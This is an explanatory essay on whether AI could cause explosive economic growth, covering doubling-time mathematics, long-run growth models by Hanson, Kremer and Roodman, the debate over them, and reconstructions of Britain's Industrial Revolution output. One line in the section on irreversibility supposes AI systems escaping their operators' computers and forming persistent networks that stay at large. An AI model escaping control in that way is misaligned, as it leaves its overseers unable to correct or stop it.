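# Could an AI-driven industrial revolution be explosive and irreversible? The arguments and the evidence on exponential growth

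## What is being claimed, and what exponential growth means

An industrial revolution is a change in production methods large enough to alter how much a whole economy can make. The first began in Britain in the eighteenth century and replaced much muscle power with machines. Some economists and AI researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to start another, in which machines also do most of the mental work, build more machines, and raise the growth of world output from about 3% a year to 30% or more. The 30% figure comes from *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), which uses it as the threshold for "explosive growth" of gross world product, the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. At that rate, the world economy would double in under three years. The forecast often comes with a second claim, that nobody could stop, undo or redirect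 such a change once it was under way.

### The chain of argument

Economists treat output as depending on labour, capital and how well people combine the two. Labour is the work people do. Capital is the stock of things made to produce other things, such as machine tools, power stations, computers and buildings. Economists measure how well people combine them as total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. This is also the usual measure of technical progress. If a country's workforce and capital stock both grow by 1% in a year while its output grows by 3%, total factor productivity has risen by about 2%.

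Capital is an accumulable input, meaning that a society can increase its stock by reinvesting part of its output. Labour today is not accumulable, because a society can use extra output to make more machines but not more people, and machines add little without people to run them. Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic models, that the scarcer input limits output, so sustained growth requires technology that makes each worker more productive. The developed world has improved that technology by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

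The case for an AI-driven industrial revolution begins with the removal of that limit:

1. AI systems, working through computers and robots, replace human labour in most tasks.
2. The owners of these machines reinvest the output in more machines, including ones that do the work of people, and in more research.
3. Growth therefore compounds much faster than it does now.
4. Nobody can stop the change, undo it or redirect it.

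Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, defends a version of the whole chain. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost, and grants that current systems are not close to it. He argues that with AGI, robots and computer chips become capital goods like any others, and the economy can manufacture its own workforce. Today people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because there would be no one to staff additional factories. An automated economy could reinvest far more. Binder estimates that physical output would then double roughly every year. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate a similar doubling time for robot factories.

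Each step in the argument could fail on its own. AI might master office work while people still do the work on building sites and in hospitals. If machines replaced people everywhere, the machines' owners might consume the proceeds instead of reinvesting them. On Binder's figures, an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months instead of every year, and one that reinvested nothing would not grow in this way. Reinvestment might also be limited by something money cannot multiply, perhaps a task only humans can perform or a line of research that keeps getting harder. Growth would then speed up for a while and settle. Even if growth were as fast as Binder expects, governments might keep the power to shut the factories down.

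The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that objections to explosive growth are mostly doubts about the first step in the chain, whether sufficiently autonomous robots are possible. This gives too little weight to objections about scarce inputs, because a critic can accept that robots will be very capable and still dispute the growth rate.

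### Doubling times

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same time. It can be slow, although in everyday speech "exponential" has come to mean "very fast". A savings account that pays 1% a year grows exponentially and takes about 70 years to double.

The world economy already grows roughly exponentially. World growth averaged 3.7% a year over 2000–19, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, January 2025*. Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports that the IMF's latest forecast is 3.5% for 2025, 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. Davidson estimates that output per person in the technologically leading countries has grown more slowly, at about 2% a year since 1900; world totals also include population growth and faster growth in poorer countries as they catch up. The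 dispute is therefore about how long output takes to double, and whether that time shrinks.

An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles in 35 years. At 3% it doubles in 23 years, at 30% in 2.6 years, and at 100% in one year. Three doublings make the economy eight times as large, which takes about 70 years at 3% and three years at 100%.

Growth can be expressed as an annual rate or a continuous rate, and the difference matters when growth is fast. An annual rate compares one year's total with the next. A continuous rate measures the pace at each instant, with every gain immediately adding to the base for further gains. The rule that doubling time equals 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate holds exactly for continuous rates. At low rates the difference is negligible, since an annual rate of 3% equals a continuous rate of 2.96%. But an annual rate of 100% equals a continuous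 rate of only 69%, and a continuous rate of 100% means growth of 172% over a year and a doubling in a little over eight months.

### When the growth rate itself rises

One equation covers steady, slowing and accelerating growth:

dy/dt = y^(1−β)

Here y is the size of whatever is growing, dy/dt is the amount it gains per unit of time, and β measures how much harder further gains become as y increases. Dividing both sides by y gives the proportional growth rate, y^(−β), whose behaviour depends on the sign of β.

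- With β above zero, the growth rate falls as y grows. If β is 0.5, a fourfold increase in y halves the rate; if β is 1, y gains the same amount every year and its graph is a straight line.
- With β at zero, the rate stays constant, which is exponential growth.
- With β below zero, the rate rises as y grows. If β is −1, each doubling of y also doubles the growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long. This is hyperbolic growth, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

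The philosopher Toby Ord uses the same equation with a different letter for the exponent. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that economists call the exponential case a knife edge, because growth becomes faster or slower than exponential if the exponent is not exactly one. A century of steady growth therefore needs an explanation. Davidson's is that the number of researchers has grown while research has become harder, and the two effects have balanced.

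The symbol β has two meanings. In the bare equation, it sums up everything that makes further growth harder or easier. In models of research, it usually stands for only one component, the tendency of each improvement to need more research effort than the last. In this narrower sense, β can be above zero while the process still accelerates, provided that better machines add enough new researchers to make up for it.

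Now suppose that the first doubling takes 20 years, an average growth rate of about 3.5% a year, which is close to the world's present rate, and that each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The second takes 10 years, the third 5 and the fourth 2.5. The sum 20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … never exceeds 40, so infinitely many doublings would fit within 40 years. The tenth, which brings the total increase to about a thousandfold, would finish about two weeks before the 40 years are up.

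Ord describes a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff that explains why each doubling might take half as long as the last. In the model, AI researchers run on computer chips and work on making chips faster. Each doubling of chip speed doubles the researchers' speed, so the next doubling takes half the time. If the first takes two years, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

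The table compares the 40-year example with the other possible outcomes. A level effect is a one-time rise in output after which growth returns to its old rate.

| Outcome | Growth rate | Output after 20 years (today = 1) | Output after 39 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level effect: a single gain of 10% on top of 3% growth | Returns to 3% | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Exponential growth at about today's rate | Constant at 3% | 1.8 | 3.2 |
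| Exponential growth at a higher rate | Constant at 30% | 190 | 28,000 |
| Hyperbolic growth, first doubling in 20 years | Rises with output | 2.0 | 40 |

After 20 years the hyperbolic economy is the same size as one that has had a modest one-off gain. Its annual growth stays below 30% for 36 years, so hyperbolic growth can be well short of explosive for most of its course. An economy growing at a steady 30% does not accelerate, yet it remains far larger than the hyperbolic economy until the very end. The best-known low estimate of AI's effect, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, is a small level effect of about 1% on US GDP over a decade. Binder rejects this figure because it is based on AI staying near its 2023 abilities.

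In Trammell and Korinek's simplest case, machines substitute perfectly for workers, and a single number gives how many new machines each machine can build in a year. If that number stays fixed, output grows exponentially, though faster than now. The growth rate itself rises if research increases the number, as in their illustration, where the robot population doubles in one year and triples in the next. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* attributes the acceleration to increasing returns, meaning that doubling every input more than doubles output because a larger economy also innovates more. Self-copying machines are therefore enough to argue for faster exponential growth, but the argument for a shrinking doubling time also assumes that the machines improve.

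Nothing real grows to infinity, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes otherwise. Growth meets limits, so a process that looks exponential at first often turns out to be the lower part of an S-curve, and the same may be true of one that looks hyperbolic. Ord also points out that each trip round a feedback loop takes time, because somebody or something has to train the next AI system or build the next chip factory. He calls this interval the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can then outpace every exponential for as long as the loop keeps running, but it cannot reach infinity at a particular date.

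The hyperbolic formula can still be useful, even if it fails near the end, if it fits a long stretch of the real curve better than an exponential does and explains why growth keeps speeding up. Something outside the model must change the path of growth before the date at which the formula reaches infinity, so the formula does not predict what happens on that date.

Researchers use "explosion" for quite different growth curves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, require only that years of AI progress be compressed into months or less. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, call growth explosive when its rate keeps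 rising, however high or low that rate is. Binder's "industrial explosion" is a plain exponential with a short doubling time. A feedback loop alone does not show that growth will be explosive, since most technologies arguably have one, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* observes.

### GDP and physical output

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Growth figures normally refer to real GDP, which is GDP adjusted for general price changes. Physical output is the quantity of things produced, such as tonnes of steel, kilowatt-hours or numbers of robots. Real GDP and physical output usually move together, but they can grow at different rates when prices collapse, because each good counts towards real GDP growth roughly in proportion to what people spend on it.

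Suppose an economy spends 5% of its money on robots and the rest on everything else. Robot production doubles every year and the price of a robot halves, so total spending on robots stays flat. Output of everything else grows by 2% a year. Real GDP then grows by roughly 6% a year. After ten years, the economy makes about a thousand times as many robots, but its real GDP has less than doubled.

AI already shows a version of this pattern. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while the quality-adjusted output of AI grew by over 2,000% a year. These figures imply that the cost of a given amount of AI output fell by almost nine-tenths annually. The estimate depends heavily on the quality adjustment, but the direction is hard to doubt. According to a passage reproduced in *Is GDP Failing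 to Capture AI* (2026), semiconductors followed the same pattern for decades, becoming so much cheaper per unit of performance that their share of GDP stayed modest while their output soared.

Binder therefore forecasts physical output and does not convert it into GDP. He argues that military power, employment and material abundance depend on how much gets built, regardless of its price. There is also a case for using GDP, because its weights reflect what people will pay for, and a thousandfold increase in robots is little help to somebody who needs a human nurse. Physical output could double every year while measured world GDP growth stayed under 30%, so evidence that one will grow rapidly is not automatically evidence that the other will.

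### Three meanings of "irreversible"

Growth can be fast without being irreversible. For example, an economy that doubles every year will stop doubling if its owners stop reinvesting. "Irreversible" can mean that people cannot stop the process, cannot undo its effects, or cannot redirect its outcome.

- Stopping: if one US state bans the robots, Binder argues, the factories go up in the next state, and the same holds between countries.
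- Undoing: AI systems that had escaped their operators' computers and formed persistent networks, a possibility Chan and colleagues raise, could remain at large after all AI research had ceased.
- Redirecting: a government whose machines supplied both its revenue and its army would no longer depend on its citizens, who could lose the means to change it. The usual name for such an outcome is lock-in, a distribution of power or a set of institutions that later generations cannot alter.

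None of these senses entails the others. A treaty might halt robot-building but come too late to recapture an AI system that had already escaped. Elections and courts might keep working during an expansion that no government could stop, and still decide who gets what the machines produce. Binder also separates the senses. He thinks it would be very hard to stop an automated economy from spreading, but he writes that the political consequences he fears are not inevitable.

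## World output over thousands of years: steady doublings, sudden jumps or continuous acceleration

On Davidson's figures, annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred more to reach 3%. Another tenfold rise would take it to 30%, his threshold for explosive growth, and this would happen within decades if the intervals keep shrinking. The strength of that extrapolation depends on how the earlier rises happened. Growth may have sped up continuously, as it does on a hyperbola, or it may have held roughly steady for long periods and jumped twice, when people took up farming and later industry.

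### Steady doublings with sudden jumps

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), develops the second possibility. It describes world output since two million BC as a combination of a few exponential modes, each with a fixed doubling time. A slow mode dominates until a faster one, which began as a tiny part of the economy, outgrows it. Hanson first added the modes together, then tried a formula in which a new mode can either displace the old one or work alongside it. He preferred this formula, which has three modes. The last column of the table compares output at the end of each mode with what the earlier modes alone would have produced.

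| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Gain in output over earlier modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | About 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | More than 580-fold so far |

Output doubled about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. If growth sped up by either factor again, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson thought this could well happen within a century, though he was less confident about the timing than the speed.

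The forecast of a doubling time of weeks depends on the choice of formula. A sum of four growth modes fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, and it gives doubling times for the next mode that range from under three weeks to four years. The 6.3-year doubling time for industry also looks too short. Hanson's preferred formula makes the farming and industrial contributions equal in 2020, so growth should then have been halfway between their two rates, at about 5.5% a year. World growth averaged 3.7% over 2000–19.

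The formula also doesn't explain why a new mode appears when it does. Hanson suggests that each mode may need an economy of a certain size or density before it can start. Roodman (2020) observes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that, in the model itself, the processes behind every later revolution were already under way among our ape-like ancestors and just took different lengths of time to become visible.

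### How more people could mean faster growth

A theory of continuous acceleration has to explain why a larger economy should grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population growth and technological change*, started from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea without using it up. He combined this with the assumption, which goes back to Thomas Malthus, that technology limits how many people the land can feed. In its simplest form the argument has four steps:

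1. Output Y depends on technology A and population P, so that Y = A × P^α. Land is fixed, so α is below 1, and doubling the number of people less than doubles the harvest.
2. Income per person stays near subsistence, because whenever it rises, more children survive. Population therefore grows until it has absorbed each improvement in technology. If α is 2/3, a 1% improvement eventually supports about 3% more people.
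3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everybody can copy the invention. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to population.
4. Population grows in step with technology, so its growth rate is also proportional to its size. Twice as many people grow twice as fast.

This is hyperbolic growth, with β at −1 in the equation for steady, slowing and accelerating growth.

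The acceleration can continue even if ideas get harder to find. Suppose each 1% improvement in technology makes the next one β% harder (the narrower meaning of β). With α at 2/3, the growth rate of population is then proportional to P^(1−β/3), which still rises with population as long as β is below 3. Economists who have measured American research since 1930 put β at 3.1, according to Roodman, which would be just enough to remove the acceleration. Modern research may be a poor guide to how ancient farmers improved their technology, but the result is clearly sensitive to a number that nobody can measure for most of history.

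Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population going back to one million BC. Using data up to 1960, he estimated that the growth rate rose with population raised to the power 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. An exponent of 0 would mean that the growth rate did not depend on population, and 1 would mean that it rose in proportion to population.

Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated after the last ice age. Ideas could no longer pass between them, so the regions that began with more people should have advanced faster, and he reports that they did. Tasmania and Flinders Island, off the south coast of Australia, had extremely small and isolated societies. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* recounts that the society on Tasmania survived for 10,000 years, while the one on Flinders Island died out.

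The regional comparison does not need an accurate total for the ancient world, but it covers only a handful of regions, and the larger ones also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. It gives some support to the idea that larger populations invent more, but it is much weaker evidence on whether world growth was hyperbolic.

### Projections to infinity

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of population estimates. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they seem to have chosen as a joke. But the growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Later researchers fitted curves to output and got other dates. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola reached infinity in 2004, and Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2000) gave a date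 of 2052, plus or minus ten years.

Roodman made the most careful attempt. In his model, the growth rate of output depends on output raised to a power B (B is −β in the general growth equation). The model also includes a random shock at every instant, so a plague or an early invention changes both output at the time and all later growth. Roodman puts B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, using estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half.

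His median date for infinite output is 2047. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a companion essay for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, he gives a 95% range of 16 years on either side. He also ran the model forward many times from 10,000 BC. In one of these simulated histories, output had exploded by 3000 BC, while in some it had not done so by AD 5000.

In Roodman's model, the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69, although he had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output merely possible. This figure assumes that the formula keeps holding, so it does not account for the chance that the formula is wrong. Roodman does not expect infinite output. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than a century of steady growth suggests, and that it could shrink as well as soar. When he added natural resources that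 growth uses up, his simulated economy grew explosively and then collapsed.

Roodman also checked the model by fitting it to the data up to a given date and predicting the next observation. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, and all four observations since 1990 were low relative to the predictions. If the model were right, its errors would be scattered at random. He concludes that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

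The shortfall is now large. On his simple curve to 2047, the growth rate is about 1.8 divided by the number of years left until then. That gives more than 8% for 2026, while the IMF forecasts 3.1%. Growth on this curve would pass 30% around 2040.

### When richer societies stopped having more children

Economists usually explain the end of the acceleration by the demographic transition, the shift from large families to small ones as countries become richer. Kremer's argument depends on extra output leading to more people. Davidson dates the break to about 1880, after which people in the leading economies had fewer children as their incomes rose. Technology and capital could still grow through reinvestment, but extra output no longer led to more labour, and technology and capital alone were not enough to keep growth accelerating. The rest of the world followed later. Births per woman worldwide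 fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–20, according to the United Nations figures that Roodman cites. One explanation, from the economist Oded Galor, is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each.

The demographic transition explains why growth stopped accelerating better than it explains why growth then stayed so steady in the richest countries. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet output per person kept growing at about the same rate, averaging 1.7% a year since 1820. Davidson's explanation is that a growing number of researchers has offset the increasing difficulty of research, which requires the two trends to have stayed in balance for a long time.

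Roodman points out that standard growth models produce steady growth only because economists assume that labour or technology grows at a fixed rate regardless of output. If every input can grow through reinvestment, the model economy almost always explodes or decays. He therefore thinks steady growth could be a pause lasting a century or two. The weakness of this argument is that it discounts the best-measured part of the record on the basis of a theory supported mainly by the worst-measured part.

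Davidson argues that AI could restore the broken link between output and the number of inventors, making growth explosive. If AI systems could replace people in both production and research, extra output would again produce extra inventors, because its owners could spend it on more AI systems. Growth accelerated when people were part of this feedback loop, so Davidson expects it to accelerate again if AI systems take their place. His separate argument from modern growth models does not depend on ancient history.

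He sets out three ways to read the record:

- On the "standard story", output per person at the frontier keeps growing at roughly 2% a year until 2100, as it has for more than a century.
- On the "explosive growth story", the 10,000-year acceleration resumes and growth passes 30% a year before 2100.
- On the "ignorance story", nobody understands past changes in growth well enough to rule out another.

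Davidson gives some weight to both trends based on the data alone. He trusts the recent trend more for the near future, because its data are better, and the long-run trend more for distant dates. After weighing the theory and the objections, he calls explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". He also finds stagnation highly plausible, since slower population growth will mean fewer new researchers.

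His report was partly a check on a forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. She thought AI that raises world growth to 20–30% a year was about 50% likely to arrive by 2050 and 80% likely by 2100. Davidson concludes that economics gives no good reason to dismiss such a forecast, a weaker claim than endorsing her numbers. The economists in the largest survey he found took the standard view, and all of them thought it 90% likely that average growth in output per person would stay below 5% a year until 2100. The survey gave them only twentieth-century growth rates and had no question about AI.

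### Where the ancient figures come from

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BC, and few ancient governments counted their people. China and Rome held censuses, but historians have to infer population from scattered evidence for most places and periods. Many of the long series rely on the *Atlas of World Population History*, published in 1978 by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. They admitted that their early figures were hypothetical and that they had pulled numbers out of the sky, though "not often".

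Estimates of output require further assumptions. Roodman's series starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people multiplied by $400, the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimate of a subsistence income in 1990 dollars. J. Bradford DeLong, whose series Hanson used, inferred income per person from how fast the population was growing. World output figures for years before about 1800 are therefore mostly derived from population figures and cannot independently confirm what those figures show.

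The hunting period has the least data. Hanson considered DeLong's earliest figures too speculative and replaced them with two estimates, about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million by 750,000 BC. Growth from 10,000 people to 4 million over two million years means one doubling every 230,000 years, almost exactly the doubling time Hanson found, so his result essentially comes from two guessed population sizes. Hanson himself calls the data on the forager and early farming eras "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model*, on the blog Overcoming Bias.

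The economic historian Timothy Guinnane objects that many of the historical population figures are guesses. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced some of them to their sources. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

Such a series cannot show whether growth jumped or accelerated smoothly. Suppose a historian has one estimate for 10,000 BC and another for 400 BC and needs figures for the dates in between. If she assumes a constant growth rate between estimates, her figures will rise exponentially, with a sudden jump in the growth rate wherever the next estimate implies faster growth. If she assumes that growth gradually picked up, they will accelerate smoothly. A researcher who later fits a curve to her figures will recover whichever assumption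 she made. The interpolated points make the fit look more precise, although they contain no new information about the past. Roodman's small standard error measures how closely the figures follow his curve, and it would be just as small if the people who compiled them had assumed a similar curve.

Small errors in the estimates for a few dates can also change the conclusion. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, noted that if population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same pace over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000. Nobody believes it grew that much, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for the year 0 is too low, and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same pace over the previous 10,000 years would give a hundredfold increase. That is quite believable, and the evidence of acceleration before 1500 mostly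 disappears. Christiano thinks errors of that size are likely.

### One curve or a few jumps

Garfinkel accepts that growth increased greatly around the Industrial Revolution, but he finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. In the discussion of his essay, he reports that fitting population estimates up to 1700 gave a range of about −0.2 to 0.5 for the exponent. That range includes zero, which would mean plain exponential growth. He puts little weight on the result because the data are no better for his purposes than for Kremer's.

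He puts more trust in radiocarbon studies, in which archaeologists use the number of dated remains from each period as a rough index of population. Several show a burst of growth in a region at about the time intensive farming began there. He still thinks there is a one-in-three chance that these studies cannot help to choose between the theories. He also points out how much changed between farming and industrial societies, including energy sources, transport, laws and the existence of organised research. An explanation that relies mainly on the number of people leaves most of this out.

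Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in full proportion to output, with an exponent of 1. Any exponent above zero gives a curve that eventually reaches infinity, and Roodman's own estimate is 0.55. Garfinkel agreed that the criticism was fair. Roodman agreed that growth may have accelerated in episodes, as the errors in his own model suggest.

Christiano defended continuous acceleration as the simpler model. A model with three separate exponentials has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong. He argued that the three-exponential model still fits badly after 1500, when the data are best and growth sped up over centuries. He also argued that the belief in two distinct revolutions comes partly from the same kind of historical guesswork that Garfinkel distrusts. Garfinkel answered that a change from farming to industry could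 take several centuries, so a gradual rise in growth after 1500 fits his view as well. Part of that rise may have been a one-off, because potatoes and maize from the Americas allowed the Old World to feed many more people.

The evidence from before 1500 cannot settle this argument. Growth did accelerate after 1500, but a single acceleration over a few centuries cannot show whether it is part of a curve spanning thousands of years.

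A third reading is that growth between the jumps is slower than exponential. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that total factor productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year, which corresponds to β = 1 in the general growth equation. The yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports that this pattern also forecasts long-term productivity better than an exponential does. On this reading, growth accelerates only at rare breaks, and a long period without one gives little warning of the next.

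Replacing the hyperbola with a few jumps therefore weakens the case for explosive growth only modestly. In *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky argues that even if history consists of separate growth modes, another, faster mode is still plausible. He concedes that there is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a pattern, and that his case would be somewhat weaker without continuous acceleration.

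Garfinkel is more sceptical of the long-run trend, but he too thinks that an observer who knew only that growth had jumped twice should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. This estimate doesn't cover when the jump would happen or how large it would be, and both Hanson's doubling time of weeks and Davidson's growth of 30% a year depend on its size.

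## Britain's Industrial Revolution measured: was it a doubling process?

Britain was the first country to industrialise, and its records are unusually good. No government office measured national output in 1750, but excise officers taxed beer, paper and soap, and farmers and landlords kept accounts. Historians can therefore estimate British output for every year from 1700, with much firmer evidence than exists for the ancient world. They still disagreed for decades about how fast output grew.

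### Rebuilding output from taxes, farms and wages

The main method is to add up the economy's output sector by sector. Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010), in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*, used it to produce the first annual GDP series for the period. They estimated wheat output by multiplying the acreage by the yield per acre, taken from farm accounts and inventories of dead farmers' goods, and subtracting the grain kept for seed. They measured printing by counting new book titles, and assumed that domestic service grew in line with population. They then combined the sectors, weighting each by its value added, which is the value of its output minus what it bought from other sectors.

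Historians can also estimate real output by adding up the money incomes people earned in a given year and dividing by a price index. If the price index falls too fast, output will seem to grow too fast. Some use wages, rents and interest rates to estimate productivity directly. If workers, landowners and lenders all earn more in real terms, the economy must be getting more out of each unit of labour, land and capital.

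Sector weights matter because a few industries grew much faster than the rest. Between 1770 and 1815 cotton output grew by about 2,200% and iron output by 350%, while most other industries grew by 40% to 200%. Cotton output therefore doubled about every 10 years and iron output about every 21, while most other industries took 28 to 93 years to double.

Walther Hoffmann's index of British industrial production, published in 1955, gave cotton and iron too much weight. He had figures for industries that made up only 56% of industrial output, and he scaled up all their weights to reach 100%. This roughly doubled the weights of cotton and iron, from about 6% each to 12%. In effect, he assumed that the unrecorded trades grew as fast as the recorded ones, which included the two most dynamic industries.

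Suppose that cotton output rises 23-fold over 45 years while all other industrial output doubles. If cotton has a weight of 6%, total industrial output rises 3.3-fold. At 12%, it rises 4.5-fold. Changing only the weight shortens the calculated doubling time from 26 years to 21.

### From a sudden take-off to a gradual one

Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole made the classic estimates in *British Economic Growth, 1688–1959* (1962). Growth rates based on their data rise from 1.1% a year in the late eighteenth century to 2.7% after 1800, which looks like a sudden take-off.

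In the 1980s, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley independently revised these figures down. Harley and Crafts corrected the weights in the industrial index by scaling up only the industries other than cotton and iron. Crafts also found that Deane and Cole's price index made commerce grow implausibly fast after 1800. The revised growth rate for 1801–30 is 1.9%. Output would rise by 73% in 29 years at that rate, but would more than double at 2.7%.

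The table gives annual growth rates and, in brackets, doubling times in years. Broadberry and van Leeuwen's figures compare ten-year averages, so one year's boom or bad harvest doesn't distort them. The figures based on Deane and Cole treat 1761–1800 as one period and end in 1860.

| Period | Total output, Deane and Cole's data | Total output, Crafts and Harley | Total output, Broadberry and van Leeuwen | Output per head, Broadberry and van Leeuwen |
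|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | – | 0.69% (101) | 0.52% (134) | 0.21% (330) |
| 1760–1780 | 1.1% (63) | 0.64% (109) | 0.89% (78) | 0.20% (347) |
| 1780–1801 | 1.1% (63) | 1.38% (51) | 1.66% (42) | 0.56% (124) |
| 1801–1830 | 2.7% (26) | 1.90% (37) | 1.86% (38) | 0.42% (165) |
| 1830–1870 | 2.5% (28) | – | 2.40% (29) | 1.20% (58) |

The two later series show almost the same growth rate for 1700–1830 as a whole, about 1.06% a year. Crafts and Harley's rate for 1760–80 is lower, mainly because they found that farm output nearly stopped growing and Broadberry and van Leeuwen did not. The agreement is weaker evidence for industry, because Broadberry and van Leeuwen reused much of the earlier data and applied very similar weights. Pol Antràs and Hans-Joachim Voth provide a better check, using wages, rents and profits. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, reports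 that they too found slow productivity growth. In a later book, Stephen Broadberry and four co-authors extended the series back to 1270 and found slow but steady growth in output per head throughout.

Much of the growth before 1830 came from rising population, which accounts for 1.44 percentage points of the 1.86% annual growth in 1801–30. Total output rose about eightfold between the 1700s and the 1860s, or three doublings, but output per head only a little more than doubled. *Made in America?* (Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor, 2008) gives a lower estimate, in which income per person rose 45% between the 1760s and the 1850s, so living standards did not double during the classic period of the Industrial Revolution.

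A fast-growing industry can at first add little to the growth of a whole economy, as cotton and iron did in Britain. Crafts puts the cotton industry's capital stock, in constant prices, at £1.9 million in 1780 and £46 million in 1860, so it doubled about every 17 years. The iron industry's rose from £1.1 million to £44 million, doubling every 15 years. Capital in the woollen industry took almost a century to double. All industry, including the slow-growing trades, made up only 36% of GDP in 1841. Farming made up another 22%, and at its growth rate after 1830, its output would have taken about 93 years to double.

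### When productivity began to grow

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate English productivity from 1250 to 1870 without measuring output at all. Their main data are population and the real wages of unskilled building workers, which are among the best-recorded economic quantities over such a long period. In the simplest version of their model, output Y depends on productivity A, land Z and labour L:

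Y = A × Z^s × L^(1−s)

Land is fixed, as in Kremer's model, and the exponent s measures its importance, so that 1% more land would raise output by s%. Employers hire workers until the last one adds only as much as he costs, which makes the wage

W = (1 − s) × A × (Z/L)^s

More people means less land per person and so lower wages. If population grows and wages fall by less than this formula predicts, productivity must have risen.

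To find s, they used the Black Death, which reached England in 1348. It cut the population sharply for reasons unrelated to the economy, so the change in wages between the 1340s and the 1360s shows how strongly wages respond to the number of workers. They estimated s at 0.70, meaning that a 1% fall in population raised wages by about 0.7%.

Repeated plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. Wages fell again as the population recovered. By 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels, which could not have happened if productivity had grown much in between. After that, population and wages began to rise together.

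Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity growth was zero before about 1600. They estimate that growth most likely began in 1600, but the simple model gives only a 73% probability that it began before 1680. Their finding conflicts with Broadberry's long series, which shows slow growth in the medieval period. This is partly because Broadberry's series measures output per head, which can rise without productivity growth if workers have more capital or work more days.

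Their full model adds capital, lets population growth respond to income, and lets s change after 1760, when data on land rents and capital become available. In the model, landowners receive a share s of output, so if output triples while rents rise by only half, s must have halved. English rents rose only modestly after 1760 even though labour and capital grew very fast, so the estimate of s falls from 0.54 in 1760 to 0.29 in 1860.

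This has a large effect on estimated productivity growth, shown here per decade:

| Version of the model | Before 1600 | 1600–1800 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital, importance of land constant | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, importance of land falling after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Productivity growth speeds up by 13 percentage points a decade after 1810 if land stays as important as before, but by only 3 points if its importance can fall. The falling importance of land therefore accounts for roughly three-quarters of the acceleration in measured productivity. Productivity would double in 43 years at 16% growth a decade, and in about 140 years at 5%.

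The distinction between productivity growth and structural change is partly a matter of labelling. As Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge, a machine that lets people produce more without more land counts as a productivity improvement in a simple model and a structural change in a more detailed one. The exact growth rates are also less certain than the break between them. The 5% figure has a 95% range of 3% to 8%, and adjusting for changes in days worked gives 3% a decade before 1800 and 6% after.

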